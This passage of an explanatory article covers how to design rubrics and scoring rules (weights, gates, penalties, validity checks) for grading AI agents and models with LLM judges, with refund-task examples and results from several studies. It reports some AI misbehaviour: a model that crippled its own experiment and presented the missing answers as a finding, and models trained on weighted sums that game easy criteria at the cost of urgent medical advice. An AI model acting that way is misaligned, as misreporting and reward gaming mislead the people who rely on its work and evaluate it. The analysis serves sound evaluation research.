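Peralta and colleagues also looked at 364 accepted changes. In 15.4% of them, a reviewer had asked for revisions or made them personally. Most of these revisions concerned missing tests, configuration or the project's conventions rather than whether the change worked. Such faults often take some of a reviewer's time without making the work worthless, which is a reason to give them less weight than a functional failure.

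### Charts, reports and other office work

Code has unusually strict conventions, so evidence from other kinds of work is also useful. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research articles, interactive data tools and plans for experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help.

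In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but that every task would still have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts to follow, but it put so much information into its own that the chart failed to communicate. An Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart for the same task. By the working test, the clutter in Fable 5.1's chart is a functional problem rather than a stylistic one, because readers use a chart to see a pattern and could not see it in this one.

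Other failures were unrelated to presentation. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the tested models' output length so severely that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hand grading evidently measures something that the benchmarks miss. Style can't account for all of it, because the weaknesses in the research tasks included reusing existing ideas and settling for a first attempt. The models also struggled to pick out the key findings. This weakness is hard to classify as either substance or presentation,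 but it matters because a reader who can't find a report's main result loses most of the report's value.

The premise is false if "style" covers everything about presentation, as the rejected code and the cluttered chart show. If "style" covers only what fails the working test, the premise is true by definition, but a developer still has to check each criterion to find out whether it counts as style.

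### Whether style verdicts are less reliable

We might expect LLM judges to do worse on tone than on facts, because tone seems more subjective. Pan and colleagues sorted RubricEval's 3,486 cases into four types and measured how often four LLM judges gave the right verdict on each. Content criteria ask for particular information or topics. Form criteria cover quantity, format and order. Quality criteria include clarity, the handling of conditions and whether the model completed the task. Style criteria cover tone, language, persona and consistency with earlier turns of a conversation. The table shows accuracy in percent.

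| Type | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 76.9 | 86.1 | 72.2 | 81.0 |
| Form | 77.6 | 87.5 | 67.0 | 87.3 |
| Quality | 75.6 | 84.5 | 70.8 | 76.6 |
| Style | 79.2 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 78.5 |

Three of the four judges were slightly more accurate on style than on content, and no judge's accuracy on the two types differed by more than 2.5 points. Quality was the hardest type for three judges. Differences within a type were often larger. Gpt-oss-120b, for example, was right on 87.0% of tone criteria but only 81.6% of persona criteria.

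These results call for some caution. LLMs supplied the reference verdicts, and two people who labeled a sample of 160 cases agreed with 85% of those verdicts (a kappa of 0.70), so gaps of two or three points mean little. RubricEval also includes only criteria on which four LLM judges had initially disagreed. If judges disagree about style more often than about content, this selection would hide the difference. The criteria also all come from explicit instructions. "Keeps a friendly tone throughout" gives a judge more guidance than "is well written", the kind of criterion people add when nobody has asked for a particular style.

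The quality criteria, such as whether each sentence conveys a clear meaning, are probably a better guide to how judges would handle "is well written". On these criteria, the four judges were right between 72.5% and 83.2% of the time, and three of them did worse than they did overall. So the premise seems true of vague criteria but doubtful for specific ones, whether they concern style or content.

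Scores also depend on how the judge grades. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same model's answers on another benchmark. When the judges marked all the criteria at once and gave no reasons, the scores ranged from 55% to 80%. When they marked each criterion separately and reasoned first, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. Grading this way can make verdicts on style, and on every other kind of criterion, depend less on the choice of judge, though a 12-point gap is still large.

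### Whether style is easier to game

LLM judges confuse presentation with substance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges for medical tasks. They warn that a judge may favor longer answers, give too much credit to weak but fluent reasoning, and prefer the output of related models. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models, which learn to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers, also tend to pick up on length and formatting quirks. In Epoch's November round, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

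Removing style criteria such as "The answer is fluent" from a rubric wouldn't prevent most of these cases, because they are examples of the halo effect. The halo effect is also a problem for functional criteria, at least when they are broad and an LLM judge decides them.

Li and colleagues list precautions including hiding which model wrote an answer, controlling for length, changing the order of the answers in a pair and combining several judgements. Checking whether length alone could predict the verdicts also helps.

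A specific style criterion is easy to satisfy, but an agent that satisfies it isn't necessarily gaming it. If the rubric rewards emails under 80 words and the agent learns to write them, the shop gets what it asked for. During training, however, the model may collect easy style points instead of solving the harder part of the task. This effect should fade with a yes-or-no criterion, because once every attempt greets the customer by name, the greeting adds the same amount to every score and no longer affects which attempts score above average. A warmth rating from 1 to 10 leaves more room for the score to rise, so a judge that favors sympathy may keep rewarding the model for adding more.

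For some style criteria, a program can replace the judge. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, divide the reward for an answer into three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- the rubric score, r, from an LLM judge that marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met
- the code score, c, which is the share of explicit limits on things like length, format and forbidden words that the answer passes
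- the overall score, g, which is an LLM judge's mark out of 10 for the whole answer, divided by 10

If the prompt contains any limits that a program can check, the reward is

reward = (r + c + αg) / (2 + α)

Here α sets how much the overall score counts. If there are no such limits, c drops out and the divisor becomes 1 + α.

Weng and colleagues tested this with α = 1 on RewardBench-2. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the score on precise instructions rose from 34.4 to 53.8, the largest gain across the six categories. A stronger judge improved from 61.8 to 71.0 on the same category, also its largest gain. Rubrics and code both contributed to the new scores, so we can't attribute the gains to the code alone, but the pattern is what we would expect if LLM judges are bad at counting words.

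The formula also gives style a surprising amount of influence. If a prompt has a single checkable limit, such as a maximum of 200 words, that limit determines a third of the reward when α is 1, as much as all the rubric criteria combined. Weng and colleagues gradually reduce α during training, which makes the word limit count for even more. This may be right when the user insisted on 200 words, but it is a lot for a limit mentioned in passing.

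### Including style at a lower weight

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues think a rubric should cover style along with accuracy, logic, completeness and safety, but that factual correctness must outweigh stylistic clarity. In their experiments, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. One version of the method converted these labels to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

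They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions and compared the results with training on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Style earns no points on a multiple-choice test, so including some style in the rubrics evidently didn't stop the model from getting better at finding correct answers.

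The study by Gunjal and colleagues is weak support for including style, because it did not compare rubrics with and without it. Their rule that correctness must count for more than style is a design principle, not a finding. The method that did best overall didn't use the numerical weights. It gave the judge all the criteria with their labels and asked for a single score, so we can't tell how much style counted. Another version applied the same general criteria, such as "response is concise", to every question and weighted them equally. It did worse, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to the lack of question-specific criteria. Giving concision the same weight as correctness may also have contributed.

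Giving the style criteria low weights would fix the refund example. If each of the four style criteria has a weight of 0.3 and each functional criterion has a weight of 1, run C scores 4.2/5.2, or 0.81, and run D, in which the agent used the right card, now comes first with 4.6/5.2, or 0.88. But the result depends on how many style criteria there are. If there were eight, and the charming email met all of them while the curt one met only four, run C would lead again by 0.84 to 0.81. A rubric meant to put correctness first therefore needs a limit on the total weight of style as well as a low weight for each style criterion.

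### Choosing what to do with a style criterion

A developer can leave style out, report it separately or include it in the main score. The table shows how each choice affects the scores of the two refund runs, using the original four style criteria.

| Treatment of style | Run C (wrong card, charming email) | Run D (all correct, curt email) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Reported separately | 0.75 for function, 1.00 for style | 1.00 for function, 0.50 for style |
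| Included with equal weight | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Included with a weight of 0.3 each | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Leaving style out of a rubric is the best choice when nobody can name a use of the output for which style matters. It also means fewer judgments to make. The risk is that the developer has overlooked someone who uses the result. For example, a benchmark that tests only whether code works doesn't measure how easily other people can maintain it.

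A separate style score makes sense when style matters but shouldn't make up for a functional failure. For example, a shop can first rule out agents that send money to the wrong card, then compare the emails of the rest. But two scores don't always produce a ranking, and training usually requires a single number, so the developer may have to decide how much weight to give style.

If a style criterion counts toward the main score, the rubric should explain what use depends on it, as in "The summary fits on one page, because the board reads it during the meeting". For a condolence letter, the reason might even justify making tone a gate, since a letter with the wrong tone can't be sent. Stating the reason also helps with borderline cases. A judge who knows why the summary has to fit on one page can fail one that fits only in tiny print. If the board starts reading its papers the night before,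 the rubric's maintainers will know they can remove the limit.

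## Weights, gates and partial credit

Giving style a low weight matters because, in a weighted sum, success on one criterion can offset failure on another. *Not All Criteria Matter* gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France. One answer says only that it is Paris, while the other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. If the rubric gives equal weight to correctness, the heading and the closing, the right answer scores 1/3 and the wrong one scores 2/3.

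This compensation is acceptable if the user would accept the exchange. Someone reading a market report may not mind that it leaves out one minor risk if it covers another in more depth. But nobody asking for the name of a capital city would accept the wrong one because the response had a friendly closing.

Weights can rule out a bad trade-off only if the essential criterion weighs more than all the others combined. At most one criterion can do that, but the shop would call at least two criteria in the refund rubric essential: the amount and the card.

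### The score left after one serious failure

Aich and colleagues measure compensation with failure score retention, the share of the score left when a response fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. If all the weights are positive,

failure score retention = 1 − (weight of the failed criterion / total weight)

With ten equal criteria, this is 1 − 1/10, or 0.90. If several criteria are essential, Aich and colleagues use the one with the lowest weight, so the figure describes the worst case.

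In one example, a memo has to recommend whether to freeze a project for outside review. A badly weighted rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, an error figure and clear headings, but only 1 point for the right recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15/16, or 0.94. A better rubric gives 5 points for the recommendation, 3 for the error figure and 1 for the filename, so the same memo can score at most 4/9, or 0.44.

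Aich and colleagues calculated retention for 60 expert-written rubrics. Half came from GDPval, which tests models on professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on technical command-line tasks. Average retention was 0.95, so a response could typically fail an essential criterion and still clear a pass mark of 0.9. The high average is partly due to the rubrics' length, since any rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria has a retention of 0.95. The calculation also does not account for any gates the rubrics may have.

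They then checked whether the experts had put the most weight on the criteria that a panel considered essential. The average correlation was only about 0.2 across the 48 rubrics for which they could calculate it. In 10 of those it was negative, meaning that the less essential criteria tended to have more weight.

GPT-5.5 acted as the panel, writing five expert profiles for each task and then voting as each expert. The 10 rubrics are therefore cases where human experts disagreed with a language model, and the experts may have had knowledge that the model lacked. The five votes are also not independent, because one model cast them all. The same votes determined which criteria counted as essential in the retention figure.

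Some of the negative correlations could also be due to chance, because the rubrics averaged only about 15 criteria each. By a rough calculation, if every rubric had a true correlation of 0.2, about 11 of the 48 would still come out negative. So the finding doesn't show that a fifth of expert rubrics are weighted backwards, though it is a good reason to check a rubric's weights.

### Weights from pairwise comparisons

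It is hard to choose sensible weights for 20 criteria at once. *Not All Criteria Matter* proposes Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), which asks a language model to compare two criteria at a time:

1. The model reads the user's request and the whole rubric, but no answers. For each pair of criteria, it decides which should carry more weight, or that neither should. It makes every comparison twice, with the criteria in opposite orders, because the order can affect its choice.
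2. ICW records the results in a matrix. If both comparisons favor criterion i over criterion j, the entry in row i and column j is a fixed number α, such as 3, and the opposite entry is 1/α. Otherwise both entries are 1. This is called a reciprocal matrix.
3. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector. These are the positive weights w, adding up to 1, for which Aw = λw, where A is the matrix and λ is its largest eigenvalue. Multiplying the matrix by these weights scales them all by the same factor.
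4. ICW checks whether the comparisons fit together. With K criteria, λ equals K if they fit perfectly and is larger if they don't. The inconsistency index is (λ − K) / (K − 1), which ICW divides by the average index of random matrices of the same size. If the result is too high, the model repeats the comparisons with its earlier choices and reasons in view. ICW keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent.

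For the question about France, suppose the model considers the right city more important than the heading and the closing, and has no preference between those two. With α = 3, the matrix and weights are:

| | City | Heading | Closing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Heading | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Closing | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

Multiplying the first row by the weights gives 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.8, which is 3 × 0.6. Each of the other rows gives 0.6, which is 3 × 0.2. So λ is 3, the number of criteria, and the comparisons are consistent. The right answer now scores 0.60 and the wrong one scores 0.40.

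If the model's comparisons were circular, ranking the city above the heading, the heading above the closing, and the closing above the city, λ would be 4.33 and the index 0.67, which is the kind of inconsistency the check is meant to catch. All three weights would be 1/3, and the wrong answer would win again.

ICW makes compensation less likely but doesn't prevent it. With four minor criteria instead of two and α still at 3, the city criterion would have a weight of 3/7. A wrong answer that met all four minor criteria would then score 0.57, higher than the 0.43 for an answer that named the right city but met none of them.

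### How much the weights matter

RubricBench tests whether a judge can use a rubric to pick the better of two answers. With the same rubrics and verdicts, changing the weights made only a small difference. Accuracy was 0.771 with equal weights, 0.780 with whitened weights (which discount correlated criteria) and 0.795 with ICW. Simply having the model label each criterion's importance, as Gunjal and colleagues did, gave an accuracy of 0.782.

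The main test also used the judge that ICW helped most on RubricBench. With four other judges, ICW improved on equal weights by only 0.004 to 0.013. One of those judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 0.795 with equal weights, so changing the judge helped as much as changing the weights. Qian and colleagues likewise found that adding whitened weights to their rubrics did not consistently improve results, and concluded that criteria design matters more.

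The weights made more difference in training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, a small model trained with ICW won 23.5% of its comparisons after an adjustment for length, compared with 19.1% for the same model trained with equal weights. For a stronger model, the figures were 46.4% and 43.7%.

ICW needs 380 requests for a rubric of 20 criteria, but the weights don't depend on the answers. A shop that uses one rubric for every refund would therefore calculate them only once. In a specialised field such as medicine, the language model may lack the knowledge to compare criteria, so experts could compare them instead.

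Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence if the judge gives fractional scores, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) explains. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 for a correct amount and 0.1 for a wrong one, but 0.6 for an accurate email and 0.4 for an inaccurate one. The amount then affects the score four times as much as the email, even though the weights are equal and the judge can tell good from bad on both. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid this problem.

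### Training a model on a weighted sum

Compensation does more harm in training, because the model can learn to collect easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measuring its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

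When the reward was a weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One answer did not advise calling 911 until more than 2,000 characters in.

The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

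They then sorted the same criteria into two to five groups, roughly matching the stages of a consultation. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the criteria are independent, the benefit of getting better at one of them is

group's share of the total weight × probability of meeting all the others in the group

A model that usually fails the rest of a group therefore gains little credit for meeting an easy criterion. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause. For example, an answer that delays urgent care fails the group whatever else it contains.

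| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

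Changing the weights didn't help, and neither did shorter answers. Strictness doesn't seem to be what made ProRubric work, since partial credit within each group and a single overall score both did about as well. In all of these versions, the judge considers related criteria together. None of them came close to the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so extra material can earn points. All these scores came from a different LLM judge than the one used in training.

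The results also show where a weighted sum is acceptable. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions where breadth is part of the goal, the plain sum beat ProRubric by 62.9 to 61.1. In creative and practical writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points under the plain sum.

### Gates and penalties

A gate prevents high scores on other criteria from making up for a failure on one criterion. A run that fails the gate scores 0, and a run that passes gets the usual weighted sum. The table shows how several rules score two runs that the original refund rubric scores equally. In one, the agent sends the right amount to a stranger's card. In the other, the refund is correct but the email misstates the amount.

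| Rule | Stranger's card | Misstated email |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Weight of 3 for the card | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Penalty of 3 for the wrong card, replacing the card criterion | 0 | 0.67 |
| Card as a gate | 0 | 0.75 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |

The first run scores 0 with either the penalty or the gate, but a run can make up for a penalty by meeting other criteria. If the rubric had 12 positive criteria instead of three, a run that met them all but used the wrong card would score (12 − 3)/12, or 0.75, with the penalty and 0 with the gate.

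HealthBench uses penalties, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. Like Autorubric, it divides the points earned by the total positive points and never scores below 0, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes. *OPD Before RL* (2026) gives an example in which a user's neck hurts from looking at a phone. Three of the criteria are +9 for advice on posture and relief, +6 for suggesting fewer texts and more calls, and −5 for not saying when to seek professional help. If these were the whole rubric, an answer that gave only the posture and relief advice would score (9 − 5)/15, or 0.27.

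A minimum score of 0 hides differences among bad answers, because further faults can't lower a score that has already reached 0. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, allows negative scores so that an answer that misleads the user with invented facts scores lower than one that is merely unhelpful. However, one very negative answer can pull down a model's average, so the size of each penalty needs as much thought as any other weight.

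Gates make the judge's mistakes more serious. If a judge is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect run has a 2% chance of scoring 0 with one gate and about a 10% chance with five. It's best to have few gates and check them with code where possible. The card and the condition of other customers' orders are good candidates because a program can check both and a failure harms someone outside the transaction. An amount that is $5.40 short is easier to correct, so a high weight may be enough.

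### All-or-nothing grading

All-or-nothing grading makes every criterion a gate. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) use it in *ShellBench*, a set of 100 everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. Ninety have rubrics, with a median of 7.5 criteria, and just over half of the criteria concern safety.

The safety results strongly support the rule. Of 84,600 attempts by 19 models, 40,871 met every correctness criterion, but 11.2% of these failed a safety criterion. On a task with eight equally weighted criteria, a weighted sum would give 0.88 to an attempt that revealed private information but met the other seven.

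But the rule treats small omissions the same way. In one task, the agent has to recommend a restaurant for that evening and name the exact files that settled the budget and timing. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed all nine criteria. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name the required files. The user had asked for the files, so the criterion is fair. Still, the 26% pass rate understates how often the user would have ended up at a suitable restaurant. A weighted sum with equal weights would have given each of those 518 attempts 0.89.

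Judging errors also add up quickly. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and the judge grades each one correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors. A perfect run passes only if the judge makes no mistakes, which has a probability of

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

A third of perfect runs would fail. To pass 95% of them, the judge would have to be right 99.7% of the time on each criterion. But few bad runs would pass. A run with one fault would pass only if the judge missed that fault and got the other 19 criteria right, which would happen 1.4% of the time.

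A weighted sum is much less sensitive to this kind of error. With the same judge and equal weights, a perfect run scores 0.98 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that if the criteria have equal weights and independent errors, the variance of the noise in the score is the variance for one criterion divided by the number of criteria. Errors that tend to occur together, as with the halo effect, don't average out this way. They do less harm to all-or-nothing grading than independent errors do, because the same number of errors affects fewer runs.

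For ShellBench, human annotators checked 278 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 89.9% of them. The judge had failed 16 of the 202 criteria that the annotators passed, or 7.9%. If errors were independent and occurred at that rate, a perfect run on a task with eight criteria would pass only 52% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because Koc and colleagues chose the sample partly by verdict, and the best combination of model and software passed 65% of attempts. Still, a developer who requires a run to pass every criterion should have a person recheck the runs that failed only one.

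### Choosing a rule

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of tests for agents. Tests of what an agent can do should start with a low pass rate, while regression tests, which check that it can still do what it did before, should have a pass rate near 100%. A weighted sum suits the first kind because it can show progress before an agent completes any task fully. All-or-nothing grading suits regression tests if the rubric is short and the verdicts are reliable, because any failure is then worth investigating.

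All-or-nothing grading works poorly as a training reward. When ProRubric put all the criteria into one group, every answer within about two thirds of the sets received the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from those sets. Several smaller groups with partial credit are a better choice.

Penalties are most useful when a bad answer can be worse than none, as with medical advice. A shop deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds needs gates, because an agent can have a good average score and still send some refunds to the wrong person. The shop could use the checks on the card and the other orders as gates, then compare the agents that rarely fail them using a weighted sum of the scores for the amount and the email.

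## Checking a rubric before it is used

A scoring rule can only combine the criteria in the rubric. If the refund rubric had no criterion about the card, an agent could send the money to a stranger and still get a perfect score, whatever the weights and gates. A developer can look for faults like this before grading any runs by comparing the rubric with the task.

A rubric should have content validity, which in psychological testing means how well the items on a test represent what its designers want to measure. A rubric has it if each criterion matters to the task and the criteria together cover what the task requires and nothing more. Content validity is only one part of validity, because a rubric with excellent criteria can still produce misleading scores if the judge misapplies them.

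### Asking a panel

In 1975, the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to decide whether an item belongs on a test. Each member of an expert panel says whether the item is essential, and the content validity ratio is

ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the size of the panel and n is the number of members who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if all members call it essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do.

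Suppose the shop asks five people: the owner, an accountant, a fraud specialist, a support worker and a regular customer. N/2 is 2.5, so a criterion with four votes gets (4 − 2.5)/2.5, or 0.6.

| Criterion | "Essential" votes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The amount of the refund is right | 5 | 1.0 |
| The refund went to the right card | 5 | 1.0 |
| The email states the amount actually refunded | 4 | 0.6 |
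| No other order changed | 3 | 0.2 |
| The email greets the customer by name | 1 | −0.6 |

The greeting item probably doesn't belong in the rubric. The low ratio for the item about other orders is harder to interpret, because two of the panelists may not have considered that an agent might edit records it has no reason to touch. It makes sense to ask them before deleting any items.

Five votes are also very few. If the panelists voted by tossing coins, a criterion would get four or five votes 19% of the time, so about four criteria in a meaningless rubric of 20 would score 0.6 or better.

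Averaging the ratios can also mislead. The average here is 0.44. Deleting the greeting criterion raises it to 0.70, and also deleting the criterion about other orders raises it to 0.87, although the rubric is now worse. The panel rates only the criteria it is given, so a high average doesn't show that those criteria cover the task.

### Relevance, coverage and redundancy

Relevance is how closely a criterion relates to the task. A rater, now usually a language model, scores each criterion, and the rubric's relevance is the average score.

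Coverage is the share of the task's requirements that at least one criterion tests, so measuring it requires a full list of those requirements. The staff member's request mentions an amount, a card and an email. A rubric with one criterion for each would cover the whole request, but it would not test what happens to the other orders, which nobody thinks to mention.

Redundancy is often measured as the share of all pairs of criteria that are too similar. If the refund rubric's original four criteria are joined by two restatements of the amount, there are 15 pairs, three of which are restatements, so its redundancy is 20%. Adding 14 unrelated criteria would lower that to 1.6% (3 of 190 pairs), even though the amount would still count three times. In a long rubric, it's therefore better to read the list of similar pairs than to rely on the percentage.

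### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) names kinds of fault found in rubrics, which makes a more detailed diagnosis possible. Three experts wrote criticisms of rubrics from five collections, and GPT-5.2 proposed categories based on the first batch. The experts then revised the categories over four rounds and 85 rubrics, until they found no new kinds of fault in new rubrics. The current version has nine failure modes, which the examples below apply to the refund task.

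| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The verdict depends on taste | "The email is appropriate" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge has to check a fact without a reference or method | "The refund follows the shop's policy", without the policy |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | "The amount, the card and the email are all right" |
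| Missing criteria | No criterion tests something the task requires | Nothing about the card |
| Rigid | The criterion is stricter than the task | "The email opens with 'Dear valued customer'" |
| Redundant criteria | Several criteria score the same thing | "The amount is right" and "The refund equals the order total" |
| Hackability | A surface feature earns the points | "The closing message contains the word 'refunded'" |
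| Misaligned | The criterion serves the wrong goal or a false assumption | "The email persuades the customer to keep the product" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor criteria can make up for an essential failure | The greeting has weight 5 and the card has weight 1 |

An earlier version had eight modes. It combined "misaligned" and "rigid", had no category for weighting, and included "low signal" for rubrics that would give good and bad answers nearly the same score. Three annotators using that version agreed on 87% of labels, with an average kappa of 0.64. Kappa was lowest for non-atomic criteria (0.54) and for the combined "misaligned" and "rigid" category (0.57). People evidently disagree about when a requirement becomes too strict.

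### Damaging good rubrics on purpose

Aich and colleagues tested whether measurements of a rubric's text can reveal which fault it has. They used the same 60 expert-written rubrics whose weights they had analysed:

1. They made a copy of each rubric for each of eight faults (all except weighting), damaging about half of its criteria. For 15 of the rubrics, they also made copies with about a quarter and about three quarters of the criteria damaged, for a total of 720 copies. A language model did most of the rewriting. To make a criterion hackable, for example, it replaced the real requirement with a keyword, a heading or a word count.
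2. They measured 17 signals on each rubric. These included the average Lawshe ratio from a simulated panel of five experts, the average relevance, the similarity between criteria and the number of criteria.
3. They trained a simple linear classifier to name the fault from the signals, and tested it on tasks that it had not seen in training.

The classifier named the right fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 56.7% for a language model that read the rubric and named the fault directly.

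Hackable criteria caused the largest drop in the Lawshe ratio, and the drop grew with the share of damaged criteria. Rigid and misaligned criteria also lowered the ratio. Three other language models used as the panel produced similar drops, so the effect isn't specific to GPT-5.5, the original panel model. Removing the facts needed for verification barely changed any of the signals.

The language model that named faults directly recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A developer who asks a model what is wrong with a rubric should therefore expect it to name a fault even when there is none. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 rubrics have a serious fault. A model that caught all 20 but also objected to 82% of the other 80 would raise about 66 false alarms, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

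Some of those complaints may have been fair, though. The experiment treats the experts' original rubrics as free of faults, but Aich and colleagues themselves found questionable weights in some of them, and nobody had confirmed that the rest were sound.

### Why merging criteria looks like an improvement

Merging criteria makes a rubric worse because the merged criteria are no longer atomic. But when Aich and colleagues merged pairs of criteria, average relevance rose, and it rose further as they merged more. A merged criterion covers more of the task, so a rater rates it as more relevant.

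Merging criteria can raise a rubric's average relevance rating while making its scores less informative. Suppose a rater marks the relevance of the refund criteria out of 5, giving 5 for the amount, 5 for the card, 4 for the email and 3 for the other orders. The average is 4.25. Someone then merges the last two into "The email states the amount actually refunded and no other order changed", and the rater gives the new criterion a 5. The average rises to 5, but an agent that misstates the amount now gets the same score as one that alters a stranger's order. A rubric with the single criterion "The agent did everything the task required" would also average 5, but a developer would learn almost nothing from its scores.

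The simulated panel's ratings would not have revealed the problem either, since merging had no significant effect on the average Lawshe ratio. The risk is greatest when a program writes many versions of a rubric and keeps the one with the highest average relevance, because this process will gradually favor bundled criteria. Aich and colleagues recommend reporting the number of criteria alongside the average. This would reveal the merging but not whether it did harm, since removing duplicates also shortens a rubric. Someone still has to check each criterion to see whether an answer could meet only part of it.

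### How far the experiment applies to real rubrics

The 75.0% figure probably overstates how well the method would work for someone who has just written a rubric. The classifier used the change in each signal between a clean rubric and its damaged copy, and a designer has no clean version to compare against. Copies with duplicates had 7.3 more criteria than their originals on average, copies with deletions had 7.3 fewer, and copies with merged criteria had 3.9 fewer, so the change in the count helps a lot in identifying three of the eight faults. But a designer with a 22-criterion rubric can't tell from the count alone whether it should have 15.

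The comparison with the language model is uneven because the model saw only the damaged version of the rubric, while the classifier saw both versions. A fairer test would give the model both versions, or give the classifier only the damaged one.

Some signals help identify a damaged rubric even without the original for comparison. If we pick one hackable rubric and one undamaged rubric at random, even from different tasks, the undamaged one has the higher average Lawshe ratio about 87% of the time. The figures for rigid and misaligned rubrics are about 85% and 82%. However, half of the criteria in the damaged rubrics were faulty, and a single bad criterion among 20 would be much harder to notice.

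Each copy also had only one kind of fault. This matters most for ungrounded criteria, which the classifier caught 78% of the time even though they barely changed the measures. It could do this largely by elimination, because a slight drop in relevance with no other change most likely meant this fault. That reasoning fails if the rubric might have no faults or several, and having several seems to be normal. In two collections of model-written rubrics, Qi and colleagues counted more than three failure modes per rubric on average.

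Finally, language models simulated the experts and wrote most of the faults. Faults that models write on request may be easier for other models to detect than faults that people make by accident. The 17 signals also provide fewer than 17 separate pieces of evidence, because two never responded significantly to any fault and two others show identical effects wherever Aich and colleagues report them.

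The experiment resembles revising a rubric more than writing one, because a developer who edits a rubric has the earlier version and can measure both versions. If the average Lawshe ratio falls after an edit, the new criteria are worth rechecking.

### Rubrics by experts and by models

Qi and colleagues also used the earlier set of eight failure modes to compare rubrics written by people with those written by language models. The table shows the share of rubrics with each failure mode.

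| Failure mode | Written by people | Written by models |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | 26% | 60% |
| Low signal | 21% | 40% |
| Hackable | 0% | 13% |
| Ungrounded | 42% | 47% |
| Redundant | 26% | 23% |
| Missing criteria | 47% | 37% |
| Misaligned or rigid | 63% | 20% |

Models tended to write vague or bundled criteria, while people more often added requirements that weren't in the task. The unrounded percentages are consistent with a sample of only 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, so the smaller differences mean little. The two groups also came from different collections with different tasks, which could explain some of the larger differences. Still, the table is a good reason not to assume that an expert's rubric is correct. Tkachenko and colleagues read many expert-written rubrics before choosing which datasets to use as a standard, and left many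 datasets out.

If an expert has already written a rubric for a task, a developer can compare a model's version with it. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, define three measures for this, all based on a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each pair of criteria:

- A criterion is missed if it is in the expert's rubric but nothing in the model's rubric is similar enough to it.
- A criterion is invented if it is in the model's rubric but nothing in the expert's is similar enough. (The paper calls these "hallucinations".)
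- Redundancy is the share of pairs within the model's rubric that are too similar.

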